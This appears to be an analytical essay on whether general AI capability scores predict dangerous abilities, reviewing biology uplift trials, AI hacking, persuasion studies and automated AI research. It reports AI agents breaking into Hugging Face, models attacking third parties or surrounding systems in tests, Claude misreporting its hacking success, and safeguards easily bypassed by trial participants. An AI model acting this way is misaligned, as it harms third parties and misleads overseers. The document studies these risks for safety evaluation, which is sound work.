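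These studies probably make AI abilities look more unified than they are. Many models on public leaderboards are modified copies of the same few originals, so 1,232 models provide much less evidence than 1,232 people would. Samples that mix weak and strong models also produce high correlations almost automatically. Suppose an old model scores 20 in both biology and hacking, one new model scores 80 in biology and 90 in hacking, and another new model scores 90 in biology and 80 in hacking. The correlation between biology and hacking across all three is 0.97, even though the new model with the higher biology score has the lower hacking score. This difference matters because companies have to make decisions about new models.

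### When a separate entry is redundant

Dangerous knowledge seems to increase with general capability. In the 2024 paper *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren and colleagues gave each model a general capability score, based on a component that accounted for about three-quarters of the variation across ordinary benchmarks, and compared it with the model's results on safety tests. Scores on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks, rose strongly with general capability. But multiple-choice questions mostly test knowledge, and practical laboratory skill may not rise with general capability in the same way.

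A correlation this strong makes many entries redundant as warnings, because the general score already predicts most of what they would show. But the correlation has to be extremely high before a company can skip a test. Suppose a weapons test correlates at 0.9 with general capability. The general score then accounts for 0.9² = 81% of the variation in the test, and the typical error in predicting a model's result is

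√(1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.44

times the original spread of results. That is good enough to rank very different models, but not to decide whether one model is just above or just below a threshold. Even at a correlation of 0.99, the error would be 0.14 times the original spread.

Even if a model's general capability score rises in perfect step with a dangerous ability, a company must test that ability directly at least once to find out which score should trigger safeguards. It must test again when training methods change.

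The case for a single number is much weaker for propensities, which were only weakly related to general capability in PropensityBench.

### How training can break the correlation

Developers can also deliberately give a system dangerous abilities that its general capability would not predict. AlphaFold, for example, cannot hold a conversation, so it would score very low on a general test despite its superhuman skill at predicting protein structures. Further training could likewise make a mediocre language model unusually good at virology. A company that relied on general capability alone would miss both systems, and so would a regulator whose compute threshold was too high to cover small specialised models.

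Removing knowledge has the opposite effect. In 2024, Nathaniel Li and colleagues, who created WMDP, used a technique called unlearning to remove knowledge from a small open model. The model's score on WMDP's biology questions fell from 64% to 31%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, while its score on a test of general knowledge fell only from 58% to 57%. Under a threshold based on general capability, the two versions would have counted as almost equally dangerous.

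Further training may restore what a model appeared to forget through unlearning. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues instead removed text about biological threats from the pretraining data. The resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. They could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so a low score on a closed-book test would not show that a model with access to a search engine is safe.

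## Evidence on weapons, hacking, persuasion and automated AI research

A measure of general capability can't show exactly how dangerous a particular model is, so the main entries on the risk-based lists need their own evidence. The evidence is strongest for hacking, because people have already used AI in real attacks. AI helps novices a great deal with written biology tasks but much less with laboratory work. In experiments, AI has changed people's opinions, but these experiments haven't shown how persuasion could lead to catastrophe. AI already speeds up AI research at Anthropic, although the company has withheld much of the best evidence.

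### Biological weapons on paper and in the laboratory

Two uplift trials published in February 2026 gave very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer. Ten of them, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written questions, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one longer task, with or without AI. The longest tasks allowed 13 hours.

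Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts using the internet but no AI had also tried four of the eight problem sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information out of the models, despite their safeguards.

The other trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took place in a real laboratory. Most of the team worked at Active Site, a nonprofit that tests AI in biology. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. For eight weeks the participants worked without a teacher on five tasks that resemble parts of making a virus. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing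 a virus not known to cause disease. Half the participants could use only the internet, and the others could also use the leading models of mid-2025 without the usual filters for dangerous requests.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. Combining the evidence from all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

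This result surprised many experts. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) what the trial would find. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasters expected 27% of people with AI and 12% of people without it to complete the core tasks.

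The trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit, because so few people in either group succeeded. Even if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Suppose that AI helped only with growing cells, by as much as it seemed to in the trial. The chance of completing the whole sequence would then rise by a factor of

68.8 / 55.3 ≈ 1.24

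or from 6.6% to about 8.2%. In a group of 77 people, that is roughly one extra success.

### Why the two kinds of test diverge

A written test mostly measures knowledge, but laboratory work also requires manual skill and visual judgment. For example, a novice has to keep samples free of contamination and judge by sight whether cells are healthy. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because video shows physical movements more clearly than text can.

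Novices also get less help from an AI than it can give. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than the novices who were using them. Experts write the questions for most biology tests in precise technical language and can spot a bad answer, but a novice may not know what to ask or when to doubt the reply. In the laboratory trial, models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The people with AI made their first requests for materials sooner, but their requests were correct about as often as everyone else's. Those who used AI more were no better at growing cells, and 40% never uploaded a picture of their work.

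Better language models may not remove the obstacle if it is manual skill, but if it is knowing how to use an AI, it could shrink quickly as people gain experience and companies build better tools. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against treating their result as a worst case. In other ways their trial was easier than reality, because they supplied a fully equipped laboratory and did not ask anyone to carry out the whole process.

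### What developers' own trials found

AI companies run smaller trials, mostly on written plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares several of these trials (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). The table combines its figures with details of individual trials.

| Developer and year | Participants | Compared with | Task | Result |
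|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | 30 experts | Three groups in all | Several kinds of weapon | No significant uplift |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 people | A control group | Laboratory work | No evidence of uplift |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Groups of 8 to 10 | Internet only | Plan for acquiring a biological weapon | 2.53 times the control group's result with Opus 4, 1.70 times with Sonnet 4 |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Biologists with PhDs | Earlier Claude models | Written virology procedure | 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 |
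| Reflection, 2026 | A few novices | Another company's AI | Plan for reconstructing a virus | Not statistically significant |

The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes the trial of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan using a version of Claude without safeguards, and the consultancy Deloitte marked the results. The uplift Anthropic measured contributed to its decision to release Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. The institute found no such trial at six other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

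The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares people using Reflection's model, Beam, with people using Kimi K3, because Reflection wanted to know how much releasing Beam would add to the existing risk. The comparison is relevant to deciding whether to release one more model, but it provides little evidence about how dangerous Beam is in absolute terms, since two equally helpful models might both be harmless or both be dangerous.

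The trial of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic restricted because of its hacking ability, illustrates a problem with average scores. *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of Anthropic's results, reports that nobody in this trial produced a complete procedure, even though the newer model reduced the average number of critical failures from 6.6 to 4.3. A single critical failure is enough to ruin an attempt, so this might look like no progress at all. But if such failures occurred independently and at random, the chance of having none would be

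e^(−6.6) ≈ 0.14% with the older model and e^(−4.3) ≈ 1.4% with the newer one.

The improvement would make a flawless plan ten times as likely, but a trial with a few dozen people would probably still not produce one. These figures show how much a test could miss if it recorded only whether anyone succeeded. They are not estimates of the true chances, because real errors are not independent.

### Is biology the right entry?

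A novice who wanted to make a biological weapon would need a lot of outside help, so the ability to provide it belongs on the list. Missing knowledge may not be the main obstacle, since in mid-2025 a lack of practical skill seems to have held novices back at least as much. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. Half the participants in the large laboratory trial came from biological fields, but those with more biology experience did not clearly gain more from AI when growing cells. The trial excluded anyone with much laboratory practice, so it could not show how much AI would help a trained biologist.

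Written biology tests add little information beyond a general capability score, because the two rise together closely. Laboratory trials add much more, but they are slow. In an essay for METR (2026), a co-author of the Active Site trial reports that it cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Four new frontier models appeared while it was running. The essay proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether quicker tests are still a good guide, and recommends that companies develop safeguards before a trial proves they are needed.

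Anthropic has acted on uncertain evidence in this way. TNW's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company says its models may significantly help people who want such weapons, but do not meet its revised threshold for replacing scarce experts. The headline describes a failure of access control, which testing the model's abilities would not have revealed.

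In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked research on its models that could have led to biological weapons. *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models misused to develop biological weapons* (Zimmermann, 2026) quotes the company as saying that no developer had publicly shared evidence of such misuse before. A blocked attempt is evidence that somebody may want to cause harm, but it does not show that they could have succeeded with the AI's help.

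### How Astra became OpenAI's first Critical model

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) announced that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. In August, the company had said that it could not rule this out, and it now had direct evidence.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the training data might have included information about those flaws, so it built a similar test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. On that test, Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and produced far less text. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

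Experts then directed Astra to attack a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system. In the browser, it combined several previously unknown flaws so that opening a single file let Astra run commands on the user's computer. In the operating system, it gave an ordinary account full control.

These results are impressive, but the Critical definition requires attacks on *many* well-defended critical systems. The published examples cover far fewer, so the rating also depends on OpenAI's judgement that the skill carries over to other systems. That assumption is reasonable before a release, because the alternative is to test it only after customers have the model.

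The test results apply to Astra with the access OpenAI gives to trusted defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get its most advanced hacking features at first. OpenAI also built a propensity test from the hardest exercises in ExploitGym, the set OpenAI's agents were attempting when they attacked Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. Yet the released model, GPT-6 Astra, attacked third parties in 32% of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated runs, so a score of zero in one setting does not reliably predict a model's behavior in another.

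### Finding flaws and exploiting them

An attacker has to find a weakness and then build an exploit, a working attack that uses it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) assesses Mythos Preview on these two skills separately and reaches a different conclusion about each.

For exploits, the review combines about 15 benchmarks into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had thought the two models were equally good, partly because they compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on the older tests.

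The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws reported in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 average. But Anthropic had just offered up to $100 million in credits for such work, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a widely used program that people had already checked with several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Its real advantage may be that it usually raises fewer false alarms, which saves the people who check the reports a lot of time.

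If earlier models could already find plenty of flaws, the bottleneck was probably turning them into attacks. The largest improvement came at that step, and a checklist entry for "cybersecurity" that averaged the two skills would have partly hidden it. The bottleneck for defenders has also moved, from finding flaws to fixing them. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped find more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks, faster than people could fix them.

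Testing skills separately can't establish whether a model could complete an entire attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the largest gains on multi-step simulated attacks. According to Epoch AI, the model completed one of AISI's simulations in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. But Tom Quinn notes in a news report on the tests that they could not determine whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

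### Real attacks came before the highest ratings

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. The company estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making only a handful of important decisions. Claude's reports also overstated its success, sometimes listing passwords that did not work. *5 Takes on Mythos* notes that the *International AI Safety Report* discussed AI hacking mostly as a hypothetical in 2025 but covered real incidents by 2026.

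OpenAI first released a model that it treated as High for hacking in February 2026, and it had not rated any model Critical when its agents broke into Hugging Face that July. The ratings came before any catastrophe but after smaller attacks on real organisations. This is partly deliberate, because OpenAI's thresholds concern much greater harm, but it means a company can't assume that a model below the threshold is harmless.

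According to an Associated Press report carried by WDBO, Anthropic's view in September 2026 was that elaborate attacks no longer require sophisticated skills. Many attackers have never needed new exploits, since they can get in with a stolen password or an unpatched flaw. AI may help them mainly by letting a few people attack many more targets, which a test of difficult exploits would not measure.

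### How far AI can shift opinions

The largest study of AI persuasion is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues. Its three experiments tested how well 19 models could change people's minds on 707 political issues, with 76,977 participants in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared the ratings of people who had talked with a persuasive AI to those of a control group.

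Conversations with the AI had an average persuasive effect of 9.4 points. When Hackenburg and colleagues combined the methods that worked best, the effect rose to 15.9 points, and to 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start. Between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later. The conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a short written message from the same AI.

Tailoring the arguments to each person made less than one point of difference. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and telling it to fill its replies with facts increased it by up to 27%. Training with ten times as much computing power added only about 1.6 points. With the right training, a small open model became about as persuasive as GPT-4o. A measure of general capability would therefore miss much of what makes a model persuasive. The most persuasive models also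 tended to make more false claims.

Voters are harder to persuade about candidates than about policies, at least in the United States. Hause Lin and colleagues found in *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues* (2025) that an AI supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Similar conversations before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

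For safety, people's actions matter more than their opinions. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues tested nearly 15,000 people and found that AI conversations increased the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But they found no correlation between an AI's effect on attitudes and its effect on behaviour. If this holds more widely, the usual experiments, which measure attitudes, are a poor guide to how much AI can change behaviour.

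*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a Google DeepMind study of 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, similarly found that how often a model used manipulative techniques did not reliably predict whether it succeeded. Results also differed between countries and between subjects such as health and finance, so a company can't safely apply one score everywhere.

### From a changed opinion to a catastrophe

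None of these experiments showed anything close to OpenAI's old Critical level for persuasion, which was an AI that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. Signing a petition takes a few seconds and requires no sacrifice, whereas a laboratory worker who helped with an attack could go to prison or die.

Propaganda is a more realistic route, but its main limit is probably getting people's attention. The participants in these experiments had agreed to talk with an AI, usually for money. If a campaign got one voter in 100 to have such a conversation, and the AI changed one in ten of their votes, it would change 0.1% of all votes, enough to decide only an extremely close election. Making the AI twice as persuasive would raise that to 0.2%, while reaching every voter with the original AI would raise it to 10%.

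Zhongren Chen and colleagues estimated in 2025 that AI could persuade a voter for $48 to $74, including the cost of getting the voter's attention, compared with about $100 for ordinary campaign methods. But the ordinary methods were still much easier to expand to millions of people.

Access could change this quickly, because a company whose assistant already talks with hundreds of millions of people does not have to buy their attention. For persuasion, a checklist should therefore include how many people a system talks with and who can give it secret instructions, as well as how many points it can move an opinion. Testing for extreme persuasion is also still worthwhile, since a model that could reliably win over a few officials or guards would not need a mass audience.

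### Anthropic's measurements of automated research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives figures on how much the company's models help to build their successors. It reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its main systems in May, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

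More code doesn't mean equally faster research, and Anthropic says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Suppose a researcher spends half the time writing code and half on other work, and AI makes the coding eight times as fast. The overall gain is

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/8) ≈ 1.8

and even instant coding could only double the researcher's speed. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR giving a personal view, points out that a strict bottleneck elsewhere would also limit how much extra code people could produce. In this example, the amount of code could at most double. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that much of the new code is for work that engineers would previously not have thought worth the trouble.

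Other measurements bring the evidence closer to research itself:

- **Staff estimates.** In a poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.
- **Making code faster.** Claude has to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.
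- **An open research problem.** A team of AI agents had to find ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, compared with 23% for two people in a week. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method did not transfer well to full-sized models.
- **Choosing the next step.** Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. A separate Claude judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the person's in 64% of them, up from 51% for Opus 4.5. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

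The last result is the most informative, because judgement about what to try next may now be the bottleneck. The model is useful for catching mistakes but still much worse than a researcher who is on the right track. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, thinks the figures show that AI is helpful but not that it has made "a great leap". According to the same article, Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public days before it published the figures.

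### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

Anthropic's threshold requires the overall rate of AI progress to double, and the company's judgment of whether its models met it changed during 2026. In February it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet the threshold then in force. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that this conclusion depended mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because the model had mastered most of the company's tests.

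Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, again found that its models did not meet the threshold. According to Webull's summary, the company believed that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, though it was less confident of this than before. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company expressed even less certainty in the private version, which put the central estimate just below a twofold speedup and said the true figure could plausibly be higher.

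METR read that private version, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

METR also made its own estimate, after its staff spent 11 weeks working with Anthropic's data and interviewing about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

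The acceleration is probably real, since most of these estimates are well above 1, but the evidence for an exact doubling is weak. Outsiders also can't check that evidence properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The index mainly covers tasks with clear answers, and AI may improve fastest at those.

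Anthropic reached a decision a few days later. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a financial filing of November 10 in which the company said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models". A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold by itself. The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's expected rate of progress. Anthropic was right to act on a forecast, since waiting for proof would defeat the purpose of a warning. By then, however, progress may already have been close to double its old rate.

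More regular figures would help. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power.

### Does this entry matter most?

The argument for putting automated research first is that it could bring every other dangerous ability sooner. Suppose that, at the old rate of progress, a model capable of a new kind of attack would arrive in 12 months, and the safeguards against it take nine months to build. If the rate of progress doubles, the model arrives in six months and the safeguards are three months late. At 1.4 times the old rate, the model arrives in about 8.6 months, slightly before the safeguards are ready, and at 1.1 times it arrives in about 10.9 months, after they are ready. METR's range of estimates is therefore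 consistent with the safeguards being either late or on time.

The argument is strongest for hacking, because software is both the tool and the target. It is weaker for biology, because cells don't grow any faster when companies improve their models more quickly. Persuasion still depends on reaching people. Faster research could also produce better safeguards, but only if companies devote enough of it to them. AI research may itself be slowed by limits such as a shortage of chips, although *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

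A company deciding how early to start preparing should therefore consider automated research first, since it leaves less time to prepare for every other capability on the checklist. But a company that tracked only automated research would know that dangerous models were coming sooner without knowing whether to work on biology filters or stronger computer security.

| Entry | Does a route to serious harm need it? | Is it the bottleneck? | Does testing it add to a general score? | Did warning come before harm? |
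|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Yes for novices, less so for trained biologists | Unclear: practical skill also limits novices, and experts are largely untested | Written tests add little, laboratory trials much more | Yes, but the warning is uncertain |
| Hacking | Yes, for attacks on computer systems | Often, especially turning flaws into working attacks | Yes, if it separates the steps of an attack | Before a catastrophe, but after smaller real attacks |
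| Persuasion | Only for some routes | Usually not: reaching people matters more | Yes, because special training matters more than scale | Unclear, because nobody knows which score would signal severe harm |
| Automated AI research | Not directly, but it shortens the time to prepare for the rest | Coding no longer is, but judgement may be | Partly: a general index shows the acceleration, and company data help to explain it | Yes, but only once progress had already sped up |

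## Whether distinctively human abilities predict danger

Risk-based lists mostly describe attacks and other dangerous projects, while human-ability lists describe parts of a mind. The table below shows how the main kinds of list treat twelve human abilities. "Yes" means the ability has its own entry. "Part" means that a broader entry covers it, or that the list includes only some uses of it.

| Ability | Cognitive architecture | AGI score | DeepMind faculties | Levels of AGI | Routes to catastrophe | Loss of control |
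|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Planning | Yes | Part | Part | No | Part | Yes |
| Long-term memory | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Continual learning | Yes | Part | Part | Yes | No | No |
| Metacognition | Part | Part | Yes | Yes | Part | Part |
| Social understanding | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes | Part | Part |
| Vision | Part | Yes | Part | Part | No | No |
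| Bodily action | Yes | No | Part | No | No | No |
| Speed | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Creativity | Yes | Part | Part | Yes | No | No |
| Emotion | Yes | Part | Part | No | No | No |
| Consciousness | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |

The cognitive architecture column combines the Newell Test with the 2012 workshop's list. The Levels of AGI column shows what Morris and colleagues want a future benchmark to cover. The last column uses the nine capabilities listed by Shevlane and colleagues.

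Of the twelve abilities, only planning has its own entry on a risk-based list. Planning deserves a separate test because every route to escaping human control requires it, and the test should be a long task with obstacles. The other eleven are still relevant. Any complicated attack takes reasoning, for example, but reasoning tends to improve along with most of a model's other abilities, so a measure of general capability already covers much of it.

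### GPT-5's two ratings

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Two months later, Hendrycks and colleagues gave it an AGI score of 57%, with a zero for storing long-term memories. Anyone who expected danger to arrive with AGI would have thought GPT-5 was little more than halfway to that point.

Yet OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company treated gpt-5-thinking, the version that reasons at length before answering, as High in biology and chemistry. At that level a model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, compared the model with people:

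| Test | gpt-5-thinking | People |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, with images | 41.4% | 22.6% |
| Human pathogens | 53.7% | 30.8% |
| Molecular biology | 48.0% | 32.4% |
| Programming a laboratory robot | 15% | 22% |

The first three tests used experts, and SecureBio gave each one questions suited to their field. The robot test used a version of the model without safeguards. The model also did not beat experts on every written task. When OpenAI asked models to find the errors in published laboratory procedures, all of them did worse than the median of 19 scientists with PhDs.

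GPT-5's missing memory probably mattered little for this kind of misuse, because a novice can remember what happened yesterday, keep a notebook and ask the next question. The AGI score rates the AI alone, so it doesn't measure the danger posed by the person and the AI together.

Biology also counts for very little in the score. Science is worth two points out of 100, and a system can earn both by excelling in two of three subjects, so a version of GPT-5 that knew no biology could have kept both points by excelling in physics and chemistry. But giving GPT-5 a perfect memory would have added ten points without teaching it any virology.

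People also could not have worked out from the 57% which danger to prepare for, because OpenAI did not rate GPT-5 as High in hacking. When the security firm Pattern Labs tested gpt-5-thinking, the model solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the four hard ones. A smaller version, gpt-5-thinking-mini, did better than the full model at attacking OpenAI's simulated networks.

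This case supports only limited conclusions. OpenAI called its biology rating a precaution and had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could help a novice in this way. In the large laboratory trial of mid-2025 models, novices with AI did no better on the core tasks than novices with only the internet. The rating may have been a false alarm, and the modest AGI score may have been the better guide to the danger. The two assessments also used different setups, since Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in an automatic mode that sends some questions to a faster, weaker model.

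One model also isn't enough to tell whether AGI scores and danger rise together. They may well, because knowledge useful for weapons rises strongly with general capability across many models. But a company that waited for a high AGI score before acting would have released GPT-5 without safeguards that OpenAI thought necessary.

### A comparison for 2026

No exact comparison with a 2026 model is possible yet. AGI Society compared GPT-6 Astra against several proposed tests of general intelligence, but nobody appears to have published a full AGI score for it or any other 2026 model. The closest substitute is ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games.

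ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. GPT-5.5 was already ahead of the trend at turning software flaws into working attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July, and in August OpenAI treated an updated version as High in both hacking and biology. GPT-6 Astra then scored 62.7% and reached the Critical level for hacking. The models were good at hacking while still very poor at the games, and later both abilities rose together.

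But the low scores are partly due to the standard setup. The models could probably learn better than their official scores suggested, so a company that relied on those scores might have felt safe for the wrong reason.

A developer's announcement of AGI would be an even worse warning of danger, because it can come after the harm. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) describes the model's launch on September 3, weeks after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

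### Memory and continual learning

*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) makes the best case for treating memory as decisive. Adam Khoja helped develop the AGI score. Models of that period stopped learning when their training ended, so they began each session with the same knowledge. A human hacker who has spent a month inside a company's network knows which alarms the staff ignore, but a model without lasting memory would have to work this out again or read it somewhere.

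An AI system can often read information that it doesn't remember. *Continual Learning*, an essay on what AGI still lacks, gives the example of a home robot that cannot remember which plants it watered last week, but a written log would solve that problem. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also shared information through messages and files. In September 2026, OpenAI (2026) described "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra, and said it had built them on existing capabilities.

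GPT-6 Astra scored higher on ARC-AGI-3 when its earlier reasoning was preserved, which supports both sides. Keeping that record clearly helped, but the software around the model was enough to keep it.

Notes help only if they contain what the next session needs. Suppose a project involves 30 handovers from one session to the next, and each has a 5% chance of losing something essential (the figures are invented). The chance that all 30 go well is

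0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21

If better note-taking reduces the 5% to 1%, the chance rises to 0.74. Long projects could therefore become practical without any new kind of memory. But notes probably help more with facts than with skills. Burnell and colleagues point out that learning a skill and learning facts are separable in people, and reading a surgery manual doesn't make someone able to operate.

A danger checklist should test how long a system can sustain a project with its usual notes and files, and should not score memory separately. Continual learning should have its own entry, because a model that keeps learning can gain abilities that its safety tests didn't cover, and one copy could pass a new skill to thousands of others.

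### Metacognition

Metacognition includes knowing the limits of one's own knowledge, and models with similar knowledge can differ greatly in how well they recognize those limits. When OpenAI tested two models on factual questions without web access, o4-mini answered 24% correctly and gpt-5-thinking-mini 22%. But o4-mini answered 75% incorrectly and gpt-5-thinking-mini 26%, which implies that the newer model declined to answer about half the questions.

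An attacker would much prefer a model that can detect gaps in its own knowledge. Claude, for example, would have been more useful to the Chinese state-linked group that used it if it had not presented passwords that did not work as valid.

The same ability can make an AI safer, because an AI that recognises its own limits can ask a person for help. But it can also recognise a limit and ignore it, as Mythos 5 did in the UK institute's replays.

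A high metacognition score could therefore mean that a model is safer or more dangerous. The ability to recognise a test, which is also part of situational awareness, is the part of metacognition that most clearly belongs on a danger checklist. Stopping to ask for help is a propensity, and testers should measure it as one.

### Social understanding

The AGI score has no separate domain for social skills. Hendrycks and colleagues put empathy under common sense, the recognition of emotion in faces under vision, and theory of mind (working out what other people think) under reasoning. In one of their theory-of-mind questions, Mary picks up a can of mouldy crisps in a supermarket, and the system has to answer whether she is likely to know about the mould. GPT-5 earned full marks for theory of mind.

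Manipulation seems to require this ability, since a liar has to keep track of what the victim believes. But tailoring arguments to each person made very little difference in the largest study of political persuasion, so understanding the individual does not seem to be the main limit on changing opinions on a large scale.

Social understanding could matter far more if an AI spent months trying to influence one official, or hid sabotage from an engineer who was looking for it, but that study tested neither situation. Social understanding can also make an AI safer, because a model that understands people is better able to do what they meant. Morris and colleagues consider it necessary for alignment.

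For these reasons, a theory-of-mind score would be a poor warning sign. Testers would learn more by measuring whether a model can get people to act against their own interests and whether it can mislead a trained overseer.

### Vision and bodily action

AI models can combine excellent language skills with very poor vision. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026), models that took parts of a standard adult IQ test scored at or above the 98th percentile in verbal comprehension and working memory but below the 1st in perceptual reasoning.

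Models may struggle more with seeing visual puzzles than with solving them. Khoja and Hiscott report that top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when given written descriptions of the puzzles. Enlarging another kind of puzzle without changing its logic also lowered models' scores. An attacker can sometimes avoid this weakness by describing an image in words. Hackers also do much of their work in text, although Hendrycks and colleagues observe that poor visual reasoning limits what AI agents can do in complex digital environments.

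General vision tests can also be poor predictors of performance on specialised work. GPT-5 earned no points for visual reasoning in the AGI score, yet it did nearly twice as well as experts on virology questions that included images.

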